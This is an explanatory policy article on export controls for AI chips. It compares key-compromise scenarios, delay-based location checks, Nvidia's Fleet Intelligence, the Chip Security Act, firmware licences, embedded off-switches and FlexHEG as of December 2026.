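The number of chips an issuer must deal with depends mainly on which key has leaked. The table uses an example fleet of one million accelerators in 100 batches of 10,000. Each chip has its own device key. In the second row, each batch has a separate private key that signs its licences. In the last two rows, one issuing key signs the licences for the whole fleet.

| What leaks | Chips affected | What the issuer can do |
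|---|---|---|
| One device key | 1 | Revoke that chip |
| One batch key | 10,000 | Switch the batch to a spare key, if the chips have one, or replace them |
| The issuing key, with a second trusted key on each chip | 1,000,000 | Switch cooperative owners' chips to the second key |
| The issuing key, with no second key | 1,000,000 | Replace the chips |

The issuer could switch keys by using the second key to sign a message that makes the chip set a fuse and permanently reject the first key. An honest owner would load this message because the issuer will sign future licences only with the second key, but a smuggler who has the stolen key would not load it. The second key therefore restores control over honest owners' chips, but it restores control over diverted chips only if they were built to stop accepting the first key after a certain number of licences. The issuer also has to store the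 second key separately from the first, or a thief may take both.

Without a second key, the issuer must either keep signing with the leaked key, which lets anyone with a copy carry on alongside honest owners, or stop signing, which disables only the honest owners' chips. If the public key is in firmware, the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update, but only on chips whose owners install it. If the public key is wired into the circuits, the manufacturer can't replace it. Quorum protection for the issuing key is therefore most valuable on chips that can't switch to another key.

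Licence expiry limits the damage from stolen licences. If an intruder obtains one valid licence for each of 2,048 diverted chips, the chips can complete a seventh of a 56-day training run with eight-day licences, but less than 2% with one-day licences. The intruder can't collect a long series of licences in advance if each one has to be issued in response to a fresh nonce from the chip.

Expiry doesn't limit a stolen issuing key in this way, because the thief can sign a new licence for every affected chip whenever the old one runs out. Shortening licences only means the thief has to sign more of them.

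### Using different designs

A chip maker can prepare for a flaw it hasn't found by using more than one design. It might give half of its chips one kind of licence check and half another, or put both kinds in every chip and require both to approve. If each design had an independent 10% chance of failing (an illustrative figure), the chance of both failing would be 1%.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least half the fleet is exposed | Chance that all of it is exposed | Average number of chips exposed |
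|---|---|---|---|
| One design in every chip | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |
| A different design in each half of the fleet | 19% | 1% | 100,000 |
| Both designs in every chip | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

Dividing the fleet makes a total loss less likely, but it almost doubles the chance that attackers can unlock half a million chips. If they need only 2,048 for a training run, dividing the fleet weakens the control. Requiring both designs in every chip is much better, because if one fails, the other can protect the chips while the maker prepares a repair. But as with mixed security blocks, a fault in either design can stop an honest owner's chip, and a shared component can make both fail together.

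### Letting old chips age out

Flawed chips matter less as newer ones replace them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a corrected design, the flawed chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after 30 months and a sixty-fourth after five years.

Holders of compromised chips would have a smaller share of total computing power, but they could do as much computation as before. A group that needed 2,048 chips to train a particular model could still use old ones. Waiting for compromised chips to be replaced is therefore more useful against a rival trying to keep up with the frontier than against someone who needs only a fixed amount of computing power.

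A maker could also limit a chip's life in hardware. If each licence uses up one of 100 fuses and adds at most 10¹⁵ cycles, a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second can work for about 770 days in total. Even a thief with the issuing key can't extend this without altering the chip or its firmware. But the limit would also apply to honest owners, so the maker would have to set it near the end of the chip's useful life. By then, a thief who stole the key early would have had most of the benefit.

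## Judging the controls now proposed and deployed

By December 2026, Nvidia had begun to require location checks from some of its overseas customers, and the US Congress was close to making some form of location check compulsory. Operating licences, off-switches and hardware that enforces more detailed rules were still proposals. An assessor can ask of each of these controls what it is meant to guarantee, which keys it relies on, what the worst single compromise could do, how well the hardware resists tampering, and which kind of attacker that resistance is suited to stop.

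### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

A location check starts with a landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows. If the landmark gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, and the chip spent *p* of those milliseconds preparing it, the chip can be at most

*d* = 300 × (*t* − *p*) / 2

kilometres away. In the earlier example from Kuala Lumpur, *t* was 10 and the verifier took *p* to be zero, which gave 1,500 kilometres. If the verifier knows that signing takes four milliseconds, it can reduce the limit to 900 kilometres. But an owner who found a way to make the chip sign in one millisecond could then move it 450 kilometres beyond that limit and still pass. A cautious verifier therefore keeps *p* at zero and accepts the larger area. (The signing times are illustrative.)

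Malaysia is far enough from China for this not to matter much. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.93 milliseconds to rule out China, and signing alone might take longer than that. Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum described in 1993, is a method for such cases. The chip prepares secret bits in advance, combines them almost instantly with unpredictable bits from the landmark, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. A helper near the landmark that doesn't know the secret bits has to guess, and would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts. The method works best if the chip answers the network directly, but today's GPUs communicate through a host computer, which adds delay.

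Satellite positioning would be simpler, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that attackers can fake them. When location is instead estimated from how long a chip takes to reply, its owner can't make the signal travel faster than light. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that slowing the replies only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious.

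Congestion can also slow an honest chip's replies, but the verifier needs only one fast reply, so it can keep trying. If 10% of attempts get through quickly enough, 50 independent attempts would all fail only 0.5% of the time.

A short response delay shows only that something nearby holds the chip's private key, so a small computer with a copied key would also pass the location check. The worst single compromise is therefore a firmware flaw or other weakness that lets an attacker easily copy the keys from every chip of one design.

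A location check also can't find a chip that doesn't respond. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Eastland quotes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". But if a smuggler took a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and kept it offline, the authorities would learn only that it had stopped responding in Malaysia, not where it had gone.

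Nor can a chip answer from inside a box. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. The seller should therefore set a date by which each chip must first answer from its destination. If a shell company has 60 days to install its chips and dissolves after 30, the missed deadline will come too late to stop the shipment, though it may still expose the reseller that supplied it. (Both periods are illustrative.)

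### Comparing ways to check location

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* He and Tavenner discuss an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, although such estimates are very uncertain because they have to allow for undetected smuggling.

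Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relayed the magazine's report. Nvidia was counting only known cases, so the total could be larger.

The CSET report covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the delay in the chip's replies. CSET calls the last of these ping-based verification. An acceptable method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise and his co-authors judged that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

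A simulation of more than 10 million scenarios compared the costs of ping-based checks and physical inspections. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET still recommends combining ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections.

The cost advantage is plausible because a ping can reach every connected chip. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will include three of them on average, while a ping-based check will show all 100 as silent. Landmarks are also cheap. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if the system covers a million accelerators. The cost could be lower, since a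 demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers.

An owner who has copied an accelerator's key can defeat pings by having a small computer answer them. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how owners could pass a physical inspection by showing the inspector non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Each method makes up for the other's weakness, because a replica without a key can't sign the nonce sent in a ping, and an inspector can see that a small computer is not an accelerator. To deceive both, the owner would need a convincing replica that also held a copied key. An inspector could guard against that by having some of the accelerators run a demanding calculation during the visit.

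### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Before its release, TRT World reported that the optional software would estimate a GPU's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the tool became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on the customer's server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service.

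Each data-centre GPU has a digital certificate from the factory. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese account based on reporting by The Register, says the system uses this certificate to authenticate data on power use, temperature, configuration and network delay.

Participation was at first voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, use the tool outside the United States so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips.

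CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say how the audits would verify location. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

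The keys matter more than the number of GPUs. TecnoAndroid says Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, have attestation keys, so the limit seems to be in the service rather than the chips. Unless the service checks those keys in some other way, a report from an H100 is only as trustworthy as the program that sends it, and the server's owner can change that program.

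An auditor should also check which server measures the delay. If Nvidia's server sends a fresh nonce and times the signed reply, the owner can't make the chip seem closer without the chip's key. But if a program on the customer's server measures the delay and then has the GPU sign the result, the owner can change the number before the GPU signs it, so the distance could be false even though the signature is genuine.

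Even with good answers to both questions, Fleet Intelligence is best suited to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, because they could lose that access if a thousand of their GPUs stopped reporting. A shell company that bought its chips through a reseller may never install the software, and it may no longer exist by the time someone notices.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. CSIS says the original version applied to high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and required them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Transformer says the requirement would take effect 180 days after the bill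 became law.

BISI reports that the bill was cleared for a full House vote on 26 March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

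On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and that negotiators had made few changes. They had not yet released the package, and Congress had not voted on it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law.

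As Eastland describes it, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae says that inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip could all satisfy it. These offer very different levels of protection. A sworn statement involves no key and no tamper protection, and one false statement could cover an entire shipment. The department's rules will therefore largely determine how much security the law provides. CSET recommends that the department initially accept any method that meets its four criteria. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections would currently qualify.

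Infobae also points out that the bill would let the authorities locate diverted chips but not disable them. The bill's value therefore depends on what investigators do with the leads. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, was struggling to enforce its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. If 1% of honest owners' chips go silent each year, as in the earlier example, a fleet of one million would have more than 800 chips a month go silent without having been smuggled. The bureau would need some way to separate these from smuggled chips, such as prioritising data centres where many chips go silent at once.

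### Objections from industry and China

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They warned that such measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", according to Transformer. The association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae.

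Foster disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Part of the objection has since weakened, because Nvidia now requires customers to use its own location software and can't easily argue that such software is impossible. But the software can still fairly be called "untested" against an owner who attacks the chip. Its use on 100,000 GPUs shows that it works for cooperative customers, but is little evidence of how hard it would be for an uncooperative one to copy a key.

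Critics also said that the 180-day timetable was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Petrie replied in Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key. IAPS estimated that implementing location checks could take as little as six months. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available about five months after introducing it, which supports the shorter estimate for software that uses existing keys.

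In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia denied it and published a statement that GPUs should have neither kill switches nor back doors. Transformer notes that neither a delay-based check nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a back door. It also describes the commercial worry behind Nvidia's position, which is that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from competitors such as Huawei, although those competitors were still far behind in quality and scale.

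Supporters reply that the check reveals very little. The Center for AI Safety argues that companies, not governments, would receive the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip. It points out that data centres already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal when a developer is training a model, and says that confirming a chip is within 50 miles of its approved site is reasonable by comparison.

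This is a good defence of a simple location check, but a weaker one of Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia the power and temperature data. A regulator could address the concern by requiring a separate program that sends only a signed reply to a nonce. The 50-mile figure is also optimistic. A delay-based check could rule out anything farther away only if the reply arrived within about 0.54 milliseconds. That would require a landmark very close to each data centre and a much faster exchange than an ordinary signature may allow.

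The fear that tracking will lead to remote control has some basis. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators could in future lock or slow down chips found in restricted locations, if chips gained the necessary controls. Foster is already planning a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from working. The current bill contains no kill switch, as its supporters say, but a foreign buyer may reasonably ask whether a later one will. A clear legal limit on the use of location data would address this concern better than assurances about the technology.

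O'Gara and colleagues note that location checks could also reduce the burden of compliance for honest owners by letting them prove they haven't diverted their chips. A data centre in Malaysia that now has trouble getting an export licence might prefer monthly location checks to being refused a licence.

### Foster's plan and firmware licences

Infobae reports that Foster intends to introduce his stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, whereas under the Chip Security Act it could keep working for the rest of its useful life.

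Petrie's firmware scheme is the most developed way to enforce licensing on existing chips. An attacker who opens one chip finds no secret that can license others, but someone who steals either the regulator's issuing key or the manufacturer's firmware key could defeat the control on every chip that accepts that key. The scheme adds no physical protection beyond the chip's ordinary security, so fault injection may be enough to disrupt the license check or the usage meter.

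Firmware licences are therefore suited to controlling companies that might cheat if it were easy but don't have a hardware laboratory. Smugglers would at least need some effort to defeat them, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody has published an attack on a licensed accelerator, and the limit on cryptocurrency mining failed through Nvidia's own software.

In 2024, Petrie estimated that robust firmware licensing would take about six months and a hardware version two to four years. Ansari still called firmware licensing "near-term" in 2026. Both periods start only when a manufacturer decides to do the work. If Congress passed Foster's bill at the end of 2027 and Petrie's figures were right, firmware licences could be ready by mid-2028, and hardware versions between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

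A regulator could combine licences with location checks by renewing a chip's licence only after a check confirms that the chip is at its approved site. A chip that stopped responding to checks would then be disabled within one licence period. A copied identity key would defeat this arrangement too.

### Embedded off-switches

The embedded off-switch is meant to provide the same guarantee as a firmware licence, but its thousands of security blocks should be much harder to defeat by tampering with the hardware. This makes the design attractive against Petrie's intended opponent, a secret project with a $1 billion budget.

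The worst single compromise would be theft of the issuing key or a flaw that the blocks share. Either would be about as bad as the worst compromise of firmware licences, and harder to repair because the public key is part of the circuit. The chip's greater tamper resistance is therefore not enough reason for an issuer that can't guard its key well to choose this design.

Petrie's estimate for licensing in hardware is the closest guide to a timetable, but it was for a simpler design. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that securing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years. If leading firms had started then, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. Ansari judged in 2026 that hardware off-switches still needed research and development, which suggests that the longer estimate was more realistic, if firms have started at all.

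### FlexHEG: checking what the accelerator does

Licences and off-switches control whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also restrict what the chip runs. Their auxiliary processor would check each job against rules in signed firmware, which states could later update. The processor could block a job that broke the rules, or let a compliant job continue and sign a statement that it complied.

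One possible rule limits how many accelerators can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such a limit could prevent unauthorised large clusters, and that the same hardware could help protect model weights and training data from theft. Suppose the rule allows fast connections only within groups of 256 accelerators, so a run on 2,048 needs eight groups with slow links between them. Suppose also that one training step takes 10 seconds and exchanging results over the slow links takes another 10, so the run takes twice as long. If the developer changes the training method so that the groups exchange results only once every 100 steps, the exchanges add only 1% to the training time. The rule might have to change as training methods improve, which is a good argument for setting the limit in firmware that can be updated rather than fixing it in the circuits.

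Flexibility also increases the risk of mistakes. A licence check makes one decision, while a flexHEG might have to recognise a prohibited training run among many legitimate ones. Its software would be longer and harder to prove correct, and every device would run it. The worst single compromise is either a flaw in that software or the theft of enough keys to approve a new version. With those keys, an attacker could replace the rules on any device that accepted the update.

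FlexHEGs are the only proposal here meant from the start to support agreements between rival states, which are also the most capable attackers. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years. If work had started then, the first version would arrive between April 2026 and April 2028. It would suit a state only while that state allowed inspections.

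### What software could do instead

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has argued that software measures may achieve some of the same aims as hardware controls. Fleet Intelligence is a partial example. It is an ordinary program that uses keys already in the chip, so Nvidia could offer it without designing a new accelerator.

Some aims don't depend on the chip. IAPS separates three things that an exporter might want to verify: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, all of them will pass a location check. The cloud provider can identify its customer and see how many accelerators the customer is using, so a rule for cloud providers addresses the problem more directly than a new circuit. US rules on remote access came into force on 19 November 2026, and Eastland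 reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, also includes provisions on overseas data centres.

Software is also quicker to change. A provider can update its customer checks everywhere within weeks, whereas a new hardware control protects only accelerators built with it, not chips already smuggled to China.

Heim's argument is strongest when the company running the software wants to obey the rules or fears losing its supply of chips. It is weakest when the owner is the attacker, because an owner can change a program on their own server and send a false report. Anyone proposing a hardware control should therefore identify an owner who would defeat the software version but could not defeat the hardware one. A Malaysian cloud company that hopes to buy next year's accelerators may not be one, but a reseller with a building full of diverted H100s almost certainly is.

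### The controls compared

The last column assumes that the keys and checks work as their designers intend.

| Control and status in December 2026 | Promise | Keys it relies on | Worst single compromise | Physical protection | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check, available in software | A chip that answers is within a known distance | A private key in each chip | A cheap way to copy keys from every chip of one design | Whatever protects the device key | An owner who can't extract keys and can't explain silent chips |
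| Fleet Intelligence, required of some overseas cloud providers | Auditors can see which chips a customer has and where they are | Attestation keys in Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | A method of faking reports that works at every site | The GPU's ordinary security and some site visits | A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia |
| Chip Security Act, in the defence package but not yet law | The authorities get leads on diverted chips | Depends on the method; none for sworn statements | A false statement or copied keys that cover a whole shipment | Depends on the method | A reseller or data centre that investigators can still reach |
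| Firmware licence, proposed | A chip stops when its allowance runs out | Public keys for licences and firmware | Theft of the issuing key or firmware key | The chip's ordinary security | A company without a hardware laboratory |
| Embedded off-switch, proposed | The same, with thousands of separate checks | A public key in each block, in the main design | Theft of the issuing key, or a flaw in every block | Blocks spread through circuits that the chip needs | A well-funded secret group that must unlock many chips |
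| FlexHEG, proposed with an early prototype | A device runs only work that complies with agreed rules | Device keys, and the keys of the states that approve updates | A flaw in the rule-checking software, or theft of enough approval keys | A tamper-evident enclosure first, and tamper response later | A state that admits inspectors; later, perhaps, one that has expelled them |
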